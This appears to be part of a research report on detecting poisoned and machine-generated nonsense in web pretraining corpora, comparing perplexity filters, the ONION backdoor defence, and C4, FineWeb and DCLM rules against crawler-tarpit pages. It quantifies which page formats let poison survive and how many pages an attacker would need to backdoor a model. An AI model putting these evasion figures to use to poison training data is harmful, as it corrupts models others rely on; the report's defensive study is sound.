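Perplexity adds the context that a frequency table leaves out. The logarithm of a token's probability splits exactly into two parts:

ln p(t | context) = ln p(t) + ln [ p(t | context) / p(t) ]

Averaged over a document, the left side is the negative logarithm of the perplexity, and the first term on the right is μ. The second term is how much the context helps predict the token. Context doesn't help in random-token text, so the μ and perplexity filters should give largely the same results there. Their results differ more on the web as a whole. When Seo and colleagues flagged the most extreme 10% of documents by each measure, the μ list contained nearly half of the documents on the perplexity list.

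An n-gram model uses counts of short sequences to estimate how context affects a token's probability. *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux et al., 2019) used one to sort web pages by quality, and many later pipelines adopted the method. It used KenLM, a fast library for such models, to count runs of up to five tokens in Wikipedia. The resulting model predicts each token from the four before it. If a run of five does not appear in Wikipedia, the model falls back on the last four tokens, then the last three, and eventually on the frequency of the single token, reducing the probability at each step.

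With random tokens, the model almost always falls back on shorter contexts, so their perplexity is very high. The Markov sentence is much harder to detect. "The bridge was painted" is a normal phrase that is wrong only after "close". If the model gives "painted" a hundredth of its usual probability there, the perplexity of the 15-word sentence rises by a factor of 100^(1/15), or about 1.36, which is well within the normal variation between genuine sentences. If Wikipedia never has "close the bridge was", the model falls back on "the bridge was" and even this small increase disappears.

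Wenzek and colleagues trained models for 48 languages, scored the paragraphs of each page, and sorted each language's pages into three equal groups. They set separate cutoffs for each language because the Wikipedias differ so much in size that the same perplexity can mean different things. Word representations trained on the best third of the English pages scored 77.9 on an analogy test, compared with 62.0 for the worst third. The researchers still kept the worst third because it contained valid text whose vocabulary was unlike Wikipedia's, including conversational blog comments and forums full of specialist jargon.

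The method is cheap enough for whole crawls. Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KenLM*, scored 211 million web pages in 37 minutes on one machine with 128 processor cores, at an estimated cost of $1.42. Their main interest was the reference corpus. A model trained only on good text measures how far a page is from good text, and they found that a politely worded advertisement for online roulette could pass. They therefore trained a second model on tweets and spam messages and combined the two perplexities:

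score = 0.7 z_good − 0.3 z_bad

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which a page's perplexity exceeds the average for that model. A low score means the page resembles the good text and not the bad.

To test this, Kim and colleagues kept the 30% of pages with the lowest scores and checked what share of the pages rated educational by a more expensive classifier were among them. A model trained on Wikipedia kept 55% of the educational pages, one trained on scientific papers and textbook-style text kept 71%, and the pair of models kept 82%. Adding the pair's second model, which was trained on spam, raised the cost to $2.50. A defender could train that model on known tarpit output instead, but this would work only for poison that resembles the samples. Kim and colleagues also measured how well the method keeps educational pages, not how well it removes poison.

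### Perplexity under a small neural model

A neural language model can use hundreds of tokens of context. Seo and colleagues followed a method by Ankner and colleagues for the perplexity filter in their comparison. They trained a 137-million-parameter model on 3 billion tokens sampled at random from the corpus, scored every block with it, and discarded the blocks with the highest and lowest perplexity. The method needs no outside reference corpus because the model is trained on the same corpus it filters.

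Training the scoring model took 160 of the 216 GPU-hours, and a defender would have to do it only once. Scoring the 6 billion tokens took the other 56. At that rate, scoring the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb would take about 140,000 GPU-hours. The prior-based filter scored the same 6 billion tokens in six minutes once it had the frequency table, so it would take about ten days to score FineWeb on the same machine.

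The extra computation helps detect nonsense that has a normal mixture of words. Seo and colleagues examined documents that only the perplexity filter had marked as extreme. Many seemed at first to contain well-formed sentences but turned out to be meaningless. Zhang and colleagues found that DistilGPT2, a small neural model, rejected almost all Nepenthes pages once the HTML was removed. The HTML is so predictable that it had made many of the pages look like ordinary writing.

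As the effect of HTML shows, a neural model can be badly wrong about text unlike its training data. It often gives low perplexity to junk that repeats a pattern, because the next token becomes easy to predict after a few repetitions. It also gives high perplexity to legitimate material that was rare in its training data. This may explain why the larger model in the experiments by Seo and colleagues scored 13.2 on symbolic problems with no extra filter but only 7.9 after perplexity filtering.

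These errors don't help a poisoner who uses uniformly random tokens, because no model can predict those well. An unreliable scoring model may reject legitimate pages and accept repetitive ones, but it will still give uniformly random tokens a very high perplexity over any reasonable length. Detection then depends on whether the cutoff is low enough and whether the filter scores the random stretch separately or averages it with the rest of the page.

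### Removing outlier words

Researchers were using perplexity against poison before the large web corpora of recent years appeared. Around 2020, research on backdoors in text mainly concerned classifiers, such as those that rate film reviews. The trigger was often a rare, meaningless word, like "cf" in "I really love cf this 3D movie." In *ONION*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020) used perplexity to try to find and delete these words.

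Their method computes the perplexity p₀ of a sentence under GPT-2, then removes the first word and computes the perplexity again, puts it back, removes the second, and so on. The suspicion score of word i is

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

where pᵢ is the perplexity without that word. A large positive score means that the sentence reads much better without it. The method deletes every word that scores above a threshold, which the researchers tuned on clean sentences to be as low as possible without harming the classifier's accuracy.

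ONION cleans the sentences that users submit to a finished model, not the training data, so the backdoor itself stays in place. Across five attacks and three datasets, it reduced the attacks' success rate by 56 percentage points on average and lowered accuracy on clean sentences by about one point. In a closer analysis of one attack on film reviews, the attack succeeded every time the trigger remained in the sentence and 18% of the time when ONION deleted it.

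The same analysis shows that the score is crude for single words. ONION found 76% of the trigger words, but 44% of the words it deleted from poisoned reviews were not triggers. The invented trigger "mb" scored 86.88 in one review and the ordinary word "soccer" scored 86.90 in another, so any threshold that removed "mb" would also remove "soccer".

An older method, BKI, did work on training data. It looked for words that had an unusual influence on the classifier and removed every training example containing them. In Qi and colleagues' tests on film reviews, BKI cut the attack success rate by an average of 16 percentage points, compared with 44 for ONION. But ONION would be hard to apply to a training corpus, because it needs n + 1 perplexity calculations for a sentence of n words. Scoring the whole text once takes less computation, but one odd word has little effect on the score. When Zhang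 and colleagues put film reviews through a perplexity filter, the share that passed was only 3.4 percentage points lower for reviews with a rare-word trigger than for the clean originals.

Qi and colleagues also named attacks that their method could not handle well. In some, the trigger is a natural sentence that fits its surroundings, and in others it is a particular grammatical structure or choice of synonyms. Deleting a word from such a text doesn't make it read better.

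### The range of the measure and of the generator

A measure of randomness can detect generated text only if it captures longer-range patterns than the generator imitates. For example, a generator might choose each word according to the previous two, using probabilities from real prose. A scoring model that also uses two words of context might have a perplexity of 150 on the real prose, and it will have about the same perplexity on the generated text because three-word sequences are equally common in both. A scoring model that uses the whole page as context can distinguish the two texts. It might have a perplexity of 40 on the real prose, but its perplexity on the generated text cannot average much below 150, because no model can predict a random process better than the process's own probabilities do.

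A frequency table scores each token independently of its context. It can therefore detect text generated by drawing all tokens equally often, but not text that has normal word frequencies in a random order.

Lavergne, Urvoy and Yvon (2008), in *Detecting Fake Content with Relative Entropy Scoring*, tested this relationship when spammers were filling websites with Markov text to mislead search engines. They split each of several text collections into three parts, one to train a generator, one to train a detector and one to serve as genuine text for comparison. The generators used runs of two, three or four words, and the detectors used runs of three or four. The results below are F-measures for Wikipedia text in samples of 2,000 words. An F-measure combines the share of fakes that a detector finds with the share of flagged texts that are fake, and a perfect score is 1.

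| Detector | Two-word generator | Three-word generator | Four-word generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, three-word runs | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Perplexity, four-word runs | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Relative entropy, three-word runs | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Relative entropy, four-word runs | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Relative entropy, four-word runs, Google's counts | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.62 |

Both perplexity detectors worked against the two-word generator. Against the three-word generator, the four-word detector scored only 0.29 despite its longer range. A longer range is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Lavergne and colleagues explain that most four-word runs are too rare for reliable counts, so the model keeps falling back on three-word runs, which the generator reproduces correctly. The few remaining errors have little effect on the average because most sequences are normal.

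Their alternative, relative entropy scoring, concentrates on places where a distant word matters. After "and", almost any word can follow. After "bed and", the next word is nearly always "breakfast", so "bed and the" is a strong sign of a fake. For a word w after a history h, let h′ be the same history without its first word. The score

PKL(h, w) = p(w | h) log [ p(w | h) / p(w | h′) ]

measures how much the prediction of w depends on that first word. The penalty for using w is the highest PKL of any word that could follow h, minus the PKL of w itself. Suppose "breakfast" has a probability of 0.9 after "bed and" but 0.0001 after "and" alone. With logarithms to base 2, its PKL is about 11.8. If "the" has probabilities of 0.02 and 0.1, its PKL is about −0.05, and "bed and the" receives a penalty of nearly 12. A text's score is the average penalty over all the histories that the detector has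 counts for.

The four-word version of this detector scored 0.87 against the three-word generator, and 0.98 when it used counts that Google had collected from about a trillion words. Neither detector did well against the four-word generator, which uses word sequences as long as theirs. Perplexity is the better choice for detecting words scattered at random through honest text. On Wikipedia text in which a quarter of the words were spam keywords, the perplexity detector with four-word runs scored 0.99. The relative entropy detector scored only 0.33 because it had no counts for most of the sequences containing a planted keyword.

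As a generator uses longer runs, each run has fewer continuations in its source text, until the generator is mostly copying. Lavergne and colleagues point out that this makes it vulnerable to plagiarism detection, and in a modern pipeline deduplication might catch the copied passages. A poisoner needs more source text to avoid this, and the defender likewise needs more text to count longer runs.

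Topic is another kind of long-range order. Misra, Cappé and Yvon proposed a test that uses a topic model, which estimates how much of a document belongs to each of several subjects. A real document usually keeps to a few subjects, so its topic distribution has lower entropy than that of a randomly generated document, which mixes many. The Markov sentence about the bridge moves from a committee to somebody's second husband within 15 words, and several hundred words of such text would cover many subjects even if every short phrase were normal.

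By the same rule, perplexity is unlikely to identify text written by a language model about as good as the scoring model, since both use context over the same range. A false statement in fluent text, whether written by a person or a machine, contains no disorder for any of these measures to detect. A good model might assign "Carpathians" a lower probability than "Black Forest" in the sentence about the Danube, but it would probably assign an even lower probability to the true source of some obscure river.

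## How published pipelines treat machine-generated nonsense

The pipelines behind C4, FineWeb and DCLM-baseline, three of the best-documented web corpora, use none of these measures of randomness. Their developers wanted to remove menus, spam and error messages, and mostly did so with rules about the form of a page that take little compute. The same rules remove most of the nonsense that crawler tarpits produce. But none of them tests whether a text makes sense, so nonsense in the right form can pass nearly all of them.

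### Rules about lines and pages

C4 is the oldest of the three. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, made it from text that Common Crawl extracted in April 2019. They describe most of that text as gibberish or boilerplate. Their line-level rules keep a line only if it has at least three words and ends in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. The pipeline also deletes any line containing "Javascript", because many pages warn users to switch Javascript on.

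Other C4 rules discard a whole page if it has fewer than five sentences or contains a word from a list of obscenities, the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", or a curly bracket, which is common in program code and rare in prose. C4 also keeps only pages that a language detector classifies as English with a probability of at least 99%.

Most later pipelines judge whole pages with rules from *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which describes DeepMind's model Gopher and its training corpus, MassiveText. Under the Gopher rules, a page must have between 50 and 100,000 words, averaging 3 to 10 characters each. It may have at most one hash sign and one ellipsis for every ten words. No more than 90% of its lines may start with a bullet point, and no more than 30% may end in an ellipsis. At least 80% of the words must contain a letter. The page must also contain at least two of eight very common words,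 or stop words: "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with".

A second group of Gopher rules removes repetitive pages. For example, they remove a page if more than 30% of its lines are duplicates, if its most frequent pair of words accounts for more than 20% of its characters, or if repeated ten-word sequences account for more than 10% of them.

The stop-word rule is the closest thing in these pipelines to a test for randomness. *Scaling Language Models* recommends it for pages that look English but contain no coherent English text. *FineWeb2* applies the same minimum of two stop words in every language, also to catch gibberish. The thresholds are still in use. *FLUX* (2026) lists most of them unchanged, and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports similar quality and repetition filters for the web text used to train a model on 20.7 trillion tokens.

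FineWeb combines the Gopher rules with C4's, except the one on end-of-line punctuation, which would have removed about 30% of all tokens. To find a milder replacement, the developers compared more than 50 statistics between a better and a worse version of the same crawl, tested 16 candidate rules by training models on the filtered data, and kept three. According to *The FineWeb Datasets*, these rules remove a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together they removed about 22% of tokens.

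FineWeb's milder punctuation rule matters when only part of a page is random. Suppose someone adds a line of random tokens to the cycling club's six-paragraph race report. C4 keeps the six paragraphs and deletes the random line, unless it ends in one of the accepted punctuation marks. FineWeb's rule requires only 12% of lines to end in punctuation. Six of the seven lines do, so the rule keeps the whole page, including the random line.

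### Learned classifiers in place of perplexity

DCLM-baseline, the corpus that *DataComp-LM* presents as its best result, was filtered with RefinedWeb's rules, which resemble Gopher's. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented language model, describes using the DCLM rules in a series of simple filters that removed 76% of the raw pages. Filtering for English then removed only another 2.5%.

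DCLM-baseline makes its final selection with a classifier trained on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of good text, taken from a collection of machine-written instructions and answers and from popular answers on Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum. The other half were random web pages. The pipeline keeps the 10% of pages that most resemble the good examples. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that these examples are mostly instructions, questions and answers, which differ from encyclopedia articles and books.

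*DataComp-LM* describes the classifier as a simple bigram model, meaning that it uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words. From these, it may detect an unusual style or subject in Markov text, but it can hardly detect that the sentences make no sense.

None of the three pipelines contains a perplexity filter. The developers of Gopher considered ranking pages by how likely a language model finds them, but decided against it. Repetitive text can score well on such a ranking, scoring every page is expensive, and the model might introduce biases of its own. The developers of DCLM-baseline did try one. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on differently filtered data and averaged their scores on 22 tasks. The average was 27.5 with the RefinedWeb rules alone, 29.0 with a perplexity filter added and 30.2 with the classifier instead. The classifier therefore won, but in a comparison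 of benchmark scores, which doesn't show which filter is better at removing poison. (Some older corpora do use perplexity. CC-100, for example, follows the CCNet method and keeps only text with a low score.)

### What would happen to a page of random tokens

No published study seems to have run pages made entirely of random tokens through these pipelines. The published thresholds do allow an estimate, though.

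Consider a page of 650 tokens, each drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000. If each of the eight stop words is one token in that vocabulary, the expected number on the page is

650 × 8 / 50,000 ≈ 0.1

and the probability of at least two is

1 − e^(−0.104) (1 + 0.104) ≈ 0.5%

The Gopher stop-word rule would therefore remove about 199 of every 200 such pages. The rule gets weaker as pages get longer because it sets a minimum number of stop words, not a minimum share. A page of 5,000 random tokens has about a 19% chance of containing at least two stop words. The pipeline in *FLUX* also requires stop words to make up at least 20% of a page's words, and random tokens would fall far short of that at any length.

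The other Gopher rules would be less effective. Most tokens in a typical vocabulary contain letters, so the page would probably meet the requirement that at least 80% of words contain a letter. Some tokens begin a new word and others continue the previous one, so by a rough estimate the words would average about nine characters, just under the limit of ten. Random text repeats almost nothing, so it would pass every repetition rule. Deduplication wouldn't help either, because no two such pages are alike.

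C4 has no stop-word rule, but its other rules often remove random text. If the page is one long line, C4 deletes it unless the last token ends in a terminal punctuation mark. C4 also discards any page that contains a curly bracket, and this report's invented example of random tokens has one after "Tuesday".

Strings of random characters are easier to catch. If a generator draws uniformly from the 95 printable ASCII characters, about one character in 95 is a space, so the "words" between spaces average 94 characters, more than nine times the Gopher limit. A string of 1,000 such characters also has only about a 1 in 40,000 chance of not containing the curly bracket.

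These estimates don't apply to the poison that Souly and colleagues used to create backdoors, because each of their documents began with an excerpt of real text. A sentence or two of ordinary English usually contains two stop words, and real prose lowers the average word length, so such a document would probably pass the Gopher rules even if more than half of it was random. C4's line rule might still remove the random part, depending on where the line breaks are.

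### Two tarpits in three pipelines

*Anti-AI in the Wild* has the best measurements of how the pipelines treat real machine-generated nonsense. Zhang and colleagues ran iocaine on their own machine and sampled 2,000 of its pages. For Nepenthes, they used the original text generator and page templates but left out the slow loading, which doesn't affect the text. They generated 2,000 pages with a model trained on old books and 2,000 with one trained on web text. For comparison, they took 1,904 raw responses from Common Crawl's first six crawls of 2026 and 2,000 documents from FineWeb.

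They then reproduced each pipeline with its own extraction program, thresholds and order of steps, and counted the pages that remained.

| Pages | Survival under FineWeb (%) | Survival under C4 (%) | Survival under DCLM-baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iocaine | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Nepenthes, trained on books | 5.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Nepenthes, trained on web text | 6.7 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Raw Common Crawl | 8.7 | 15.3 | 0.2 |
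| FineWeb documents | 84.8 | 79.6 | 1.2 |

The pipelines removed between 93% and 100% of the tarpit pages. Among raw pages that the language filter accepted, 33.2% survived FineWeb and 46.8% survived C4, so an English page from the open web was five or six times as likely as a Nepenthes page to survive FineWeb, and 13 times as likely to survive C4. FineWeb's pipeline kept only 8.7% of the whole raw crawl, but most raw pages failed because they weren't in English.

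DCLM-baseline kept a larger share of the Nepenthes pages than of the raw crawl, and even a larger share than of FineWeb's own documents. The language filter explains much of the difference from the raw crawl, since it passed 99.6% of Nepenthes pages and only 24.3% of raw pages. The figure for the raw crawl is also imprecise, because 0.2% of 1,904 pages is only about four. The low rate for FineWeb documents reflects how selective the classifier is. Seo and colleagues examined a classifier trained in the same way and found well-formed, informative texts among those it gave a 0% chance of being good. A low survival rate for nonsense is therefore weak evidence that DCLM-baseline can detect it.

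The results still help estimate how many pages an attacker would need. If a backdoor attack's documents survived at 6.7%, the highest rate for either tarpit, the archive would have to contain about 3,700 of them for 250 to reach the training set. At 2.0%, it would have to contain 12,500.

### Why the tarpit pages failed

The two tarpits failed for different reasons. An iocaine page consists of a title, metadata and links, with strings of words but no article. FineWeb's extraction program, Trafilatura, found no main text in 1,999 of the 2,000 pages, which left nothing to test against the quality rules. C4 uses all the text on the page, and DCLM-baseline's extraction program keeps the text of links, so later steps in those pipelines had to remove the pages. In DCLM-baseline, the language filter removed 93.9% of them and the Gopher rules removed the rest.

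DCLM-baseline's earlier filters removed every iocaine page before its classifier ran. When Zhang and colleagues applied the classifier directly to iocaine's output, it scored 89.7% of the pages above the cutoff for keeping them. This matters because some developers now rely more on classifiers and less on rules. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) reports that the developers of Nemotron-CC, another corpus, dropped the traditional rules for pages that their classifiers had already selected, which gave them more data without making the trained models worse. Nobody has published a test of that pipeline on tarpit output, but if its classifiers made the same mistake as DCLM-baseline's, there would be fewer rules to correct it.

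Nearly all Nepenthes pages, by contrast, passed the Gopher quality rules. The generator learns from real prose, so its output has normal word lengths and the usual frequencies of symbols and stop words. FineWeb removed these pages mainly through its developers' own additional rules, C4 through its rule about punctuation at the end of a line, and DCLM-baseline through its classifier. None of these steps tests whether the two halves of a sentence fit together.

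Varied vocabulary is usually a sign of good writing, but a filter that rewarded it would rank Nepenthes pages above genuine ones. Nepenthes outscored FineWeb on the diversity index, which measures how long a text can continue before repeated words reduce the proportion of different words to a set level. Someone writing about a cycle race repeats words like "riders" and "climb", whereas a Markov generator rarely repeats a word because it has no subject.

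### Extracting the text before scoring it

When Zhang and colleagues tested a DistilGPT2 perplexity filter on its own, the results for Nepenthes depended almost entirely on whether they had removed the HTML first.

| Nepenthes pages | Passing with HTML tags (%) | Passing without HTML tags (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on books | 68.1 | 1.2 |
| Trained on web text | 23.4 | 1.1 |

The predictable tags pull down the average for the whole page. Suppose that one token in five belongs to a tag and that the tags alone have a perplexity of 3, while the text alone has a perplexity of 100. Because perplexity is a geometric average, the page as a whole scores

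100^0.8 × 3^0.2 ≈ 50

Removing the tags doubles the score, although the text is the same. Zhang and colleagues measured a change of similar size, with the median perplexity of the tarpit pages roughly doubling and rising above the filter's cutoff.

A defender who adds a perplexity filter must therefore run it after extraction. Order matters less for many other filters. *Olmo 3* notes that its simple filters give the same result in any order, and that running the slow language filter last is more efficient. Extraction is different because it changes the text that later steps evaluate.

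With the steps in the right order, perplexity filtering let through about 1% of Nepenthes pages, while the three complete pipelines let through between 2.0% and 6.7%. Adding it to FineWeb could in theory reduce the survival rate for the book-trained pages to about 0.07% (5.6% × 1.2%) if the two filters make unrelated mistakes, but nobody has tested whether they do.

Nepenthes is also easier to filter than Poison Fountain, whose text reads like ordinary prose. Zhang and colleagues found that Poison Fountain's text had a lower perplexity than FineWeb, and stripping HTML doesn't change it because the service sends plain text.

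### A home-made tarpit that passed

Text from one tarpit survived filtering far more often than text from iocaine or Nepenthes. A blogger had built the tarpit and put it on a personal website, where it served Markov text. Common Crawl had captured its pages 179 times, but these captures contained only 55 distinct documents because the tarpit reused a small stock of texts, one of which appeared under 13 addresses. Zhang and colleagues ran the 55 documents through the same pipelines. FineWeb kept 38 of them (69.1%) and C4 kept 35 (63.6%). Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for FineWeb is wide, from 56.0% to 79.7%, but even its lower end is more than eight times the highest survival rate for Nepenthes.

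All the pages passed every rule about form. Only near-duplicate removal and DCLM-baseline's classifier rejected any of them. If 69.1% of an attacker's pages survived, about 360 pages would be enough to get 250 into the training set.

To find out why the pages survived, Zhang and colleagues copied the page format and filled it with text from a Markov generator trained on nineteenth-century scientific prose. They then changed one property of the pages at a time. In the original format, 91.9% of this nonsense survived FineWeb, compared with 84.8% of FineWeb's own documents. Changing a single formatting property reduced survival to 16.4%. The text was equally senseless in both versions, so the difference came entirely from the format.

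The source of the words mattered much less. When the researchers trained the generator on modern web text instead and kept the original format, survival under FineWeb was 96.7%.

The other changes show that each pipeline responds to different features. Removing stop words reduced survival under FineWeb from 91.9% to 4.2%, while under C4, 49.2% of the pages survived with or without them. This is the closest published evidence on how the stop-word rule treats random tokens, and it supports the estimate that FineWeb would remove most pages without stop words. It also confirms that C4 would have to catch such pages in some other way.

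Increasing the density of symbols likewise led FineWeb to remove all the pages, while C4 removed none of those it had previously kept. Raising the number of links on each page from five to 60 reduced survival under C4 but not under FineWeb. FineWeb's extraction program discards a list of links as navigation, so survival stayed at 91.9%. C4 keeps the list, and survival fell from 49.2% to 28.6%. One other change in format cut survival under FineWeb to 0.3% but raised it under DCLM-baseline from zero to 4.4%.

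C4 removed about half of the pages in the original format because their scientific prose discussed sexual selection and contained words on C4's list of obscenities. Its removal rates are therefore less useful as a general estimate, but the comparisons between formats still hold because every format used the same source text.

### What reached Common Crawl and FineWeb

Pages generated in a laboratory might differ from those that a crawler stores, so Zhang and colleagues also downloaded every page that Common Crawl had stored from the eight tarpit addresses disclosed on Reddit and checked that each contained generated text. Of the 564 distinct documents they found, 495 came from a Nepenthes maze, 55 from the home-made tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain.

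FineWeb kept 3.0% of the archived Nepenthes pages, C4 kept 6.1% and DCLM-baseline kept 5.9%. Each figure is within a few percentage points of the rate for the pages the researchers generated themselves, so the laboratory results seem to be a fair guide, at least for this tool.

Deduplication would remove little of the Nepenthes text, since the 495 documents came from 511 captures and nearly every one was different. The FineWeb paper reports a related problem with ordinary junk. Removing duplicates across all 96 crawls at once cut about 90% of the text from one of the oldest crawls. Models trained on the remaining 10% did worse than models trained on the removed text, and the remainder contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. Good pages often stay online for years and turn up in many crawls, while a page of nonsense may be unique.

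Zhang and colleagues then searched FineWeb itself, which by then included crawls up to June 2025. Of their three confirmed sources, only the Nepenthes maze had pages from that period. Common Crawl had captured 53 of them in four crawls. The researchers scanned the FineWeb documents from two of those crawls, more than 443 million, and found one page from the maze. It contains phrases such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter scored it 0.985 for English. Its timestamp matches the Common Crawl capture to the second.

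The crawl that contained this page held 34 captures from the maze, so at the measured survival rate of 3.0%, about one should survive. A single page of Markov text without a trigger is very unlikely to affect a model. But the researchers could search only for pages from a maze they already knew about, so the scan doesn't measure how much text from other tarpits is in FineWeb.

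## Honest text that looks random, and the cost of removing it

A filter for random-looking text also deletes honest pages, including tables, software manuals and pages in languages with few speakers. Poison is so rare that the filter can delete thousands of honest pages for every poisoned one. Whether the filter is worth running therefore depends largely on how losing honest text affects the model.

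### Why honest text scores as random

Some honest text is close to random. Software projects often print a hash next to a download, a string computed from the file that lets users check their copy. A common type has 64 characters, each effectively a random draw from the ten digits and the letters a to f. With 16 equally likely characters, the entropy is log₂ 16, or 4 bits per character. English letters also have about 4 bits, so a filter based on character frequencies would not flag the hash, but its perplexity is high. If each token covers two characters, every step has 256 equally likely options, so the perplexity is 256, compared with a median of 42 for ordinary FineWeb text. Images stored as text can reach 6 bits per character. A model has nothing to learn from such strings, so deleting them does no harm, but deleting the release notes around them removes useful text.

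A DNA sequence uses only four letters, so it has at most 2 bits per character and scores as less random than English when a filter measures character frequencies. But each letter gives little help in predicting the next, so the perplexity is close to 64 (4³) if tokens cover three letters each and close to 16 if they cover two. The same gene could therefore score above or below ordinary prose, depending on how the software splits it into tokens. Chemical notation has a strict grammar, but a model trained on prose hasn't learned it. In one common notation, aspirin is CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O, which a filter that splits text at spaces would count as a single 24-character word.

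Tables are hard to predict because most of what they contain is new information. A cycling club's results page might contain the row "14 Okafor 1:02:37 +0:48", and a model can't predict a finishing time to the second from the context. *From Data to Device* (2026), a paper on a German-language model for phones, describes a filter that deletes lines made mostly of numbers or capital letters. Such a filter would remove many table rows and most printed DNA sequences.

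Program code looks random mainly when the model scoring it was trained on little code. A model trained on Wikipedia, which contains little code, predicts it badly, while a code model can predict much of a program from its syntax and repeated names. *SynthCoder* (2025), a paper on code completion, builds a separate filtered dataset for each family of models because the same sample's perplexity differs between families. It also reports that samples with very high perplexity tend to contain more errors, so perplexity is still somewhat useful for filtering code.

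Scanned books and newspapers contain recognition errors, such as "tlie first clirnb" for "the first climb". A reader can correct these easily, but a language model processes them as strings of rare fragments. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes a mainly French and English project that used perplexity to remove the worst scans. The developers chose a cutoff by hand for each collection. For some collections, they split documents into chunks and kept those with a perplexity between 10 and 1,000, a range that allows for many errors. In the next version, they switched to recognition scores that came with the scans, which measure the errors more directly.

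### Technical documentation

The clearest measurement of how much honest text a published pipeline removes comes from software documentation. Zhang and colleagues took 2,000 documents from seven open-source projects and ran them through their copies of the three web pipelines. FineWeb's pipeline kept 0.3% of the documents (about six), DCLM-baseline's kept 0.2%, and C4's kept 55.3%.

One Gopher rule, which requires at least 80% of a page's words to contain a letter, caused most of the removals. Documentation is full of numbers, brackets and operators. If a filter counts each punctuation mark as a word, "set_limit(10, 20)" has six words, and only one of them contains a letter. C4 doesn't use this rule, which helps explain why it kept more than half of the documents.

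The researchers chose documentation because most of Poison Fountain's text imitates it. FineWeb kept 1.6% of the imitations and a smaller share of the real documentation. Both shares are tiny, so the difference matters less than the fact that the rule removes almost all documentation, real or poisoned.

These documents may not look random to a language model. Poison Fountain's text has a lower median perplexity than FineWeb's, and real documentation probably has a similarly low perplexity. A perplexity filter might therefore keep most of what the letter rule deletes. A developer can also replace some of the lost pages with documentation from code repositories, which go through different filters.

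### Dialects and small languages

A model trained on edited prose assigns higher perplexity to nonstandard grammar and to words spelled as people say them. Other filters also favour standard English. *Data Caricatures* (2025) compared how 16 automated filters score web pages in African American Language and in what the paper calls White Mainstream English. Thirteen were more likely to remove the African American Language pages. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text.

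The comparison used average scores, so it doesn't show how many pages each filter would delete at a cutoff used in practice. Most of the 16 filters were classifiers for language, toxicity or quality, so the comparison is better evidence about learned filters in general than about perplexity. Some filters favor formal writing by design. Kim and colleagues trained one of their two perplexity models on text to avoid, and they list informal communication as unwanted content alongside spam and advertising.

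Small languages also have little text to train a scoring model on. Wenzek and colleagues trained their English model on about 45 times as much text as their Gujarati one. A model trained on so little text will assign low probabilities to ordinary words, so a cutoff that suits English would delete good Gujarati pages.

Even a cutoff set separately for each language can be too strict. *BhashaKritika* (2025), a project that generated training text in Indian languages, scored a sample of clean writing in each language and set the cutoff at the 80th percentile, so a fifth of the clean sample would fail. The developers then inspected the results and raised the cutoffs for languages where the filter was flagging good text.

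Pages in two languages can be discarded before any perplexity filter runs. The CCNet pipeline discards a page if its language classifier scores no language above 0.5. A village newsletter written half in Welsh and half in English could fail that test even though every sentence is good.

Word lists are an alternative to perplexity, and they involve the same compromise. *Language ID in the Wild* (2020) describes a filter that deletes a sentence if too few of its words are on a list for the language. The median list has about 15,000 words. Raising the required percentage makes the corpus cleaner but deletes more genuine sentences, especially those with names, slang or unusual spellings.

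*FineWeb2* used a looser version for languages whose data contained many mislabeled pages. A page had to contain at least one word common in its language and rare in others. Nigerian Pidgin shares so much vocabulary with English that its list of such words was short, and the filter removed genuine pages from the BBC's Pidgin service and the Pidgin Wikipedia. The developers restored pages whose addresses contained terms such as "pidgin" or "naija". This exemption is reasonable for recovering language data but poor for a security filter, because publishers choose their own addresses.

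Native speakers then checked 2,000 sampled documents in each of three languages. For Moroccan Arabic, the filter kept 88.57% of the genuine documents. The published percentages imply that it kept 31 out of 35, so the estimate is rough.

### Almost every alarm is false

Suppose that 250 poisoned pages sit among a billion, and that a filter detects all of them but also flags 0.1% of honest pages. It raises 250 correct alarms and about a million false ones, so only about one alarm in 4,000 is real. In general, if x is the share of pages that are poisoned, r the share of poison that the filter detects and f its false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

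x r / (x r + (1 − x) f)

Here x is 0.00000025 and the false-alarm rate f is 4,000 times as large, so nearly all alarms would be false even with perfect detection (r = 1). For half the alarms to be real, f would have to fall to about one in four million. That is even harder for a filter that tests many passages on each page, because each test is another chance to raise a false alarm.

*FineWeb2* applies the same formula to language detection and shows the problem in real data. Native speakers checked documents that the classifier had labeled as Gilaki, a language of northern Iran, and found that only 2.1% were. Gilaki pages are so rare that a small error rate on pages in larger languages produced far more false matches than real ones. The word-list filter raised the share to 27.2% while keeping 95% of the genuine documents. A second test can therefore help a lot, but most of the remaining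 documents were still in the wrong language.

Reviewing a million alarms at one minute each would take about 16,700 hours, or eight years of full-time work. At the same alarm rate, the more than 200 billion pages in Common Crawl would produce over 200 million alarms, which would take more than 1,600 years to review. A language model could review them instead, but it would also raise false alarms. If it cleared all but one in a thousand of the million honest pages flagged in the first example, about 1,000 would remain alongside the 250 poisoned ones. That estimate is optimistic because the flagged pages already look odd, which may cause the language model to misclassify them too.

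In practice, the filter deletes text that nobody has read, but people can still review a sample. A random sample of 400 flagged pages would contain 0.1 poisoned pages on average, so reviewers would probably find none. But the sample is large enough to estimate, to within about five percentage points, what share of the deleted pages are manuals, tables or pages in a particular language.

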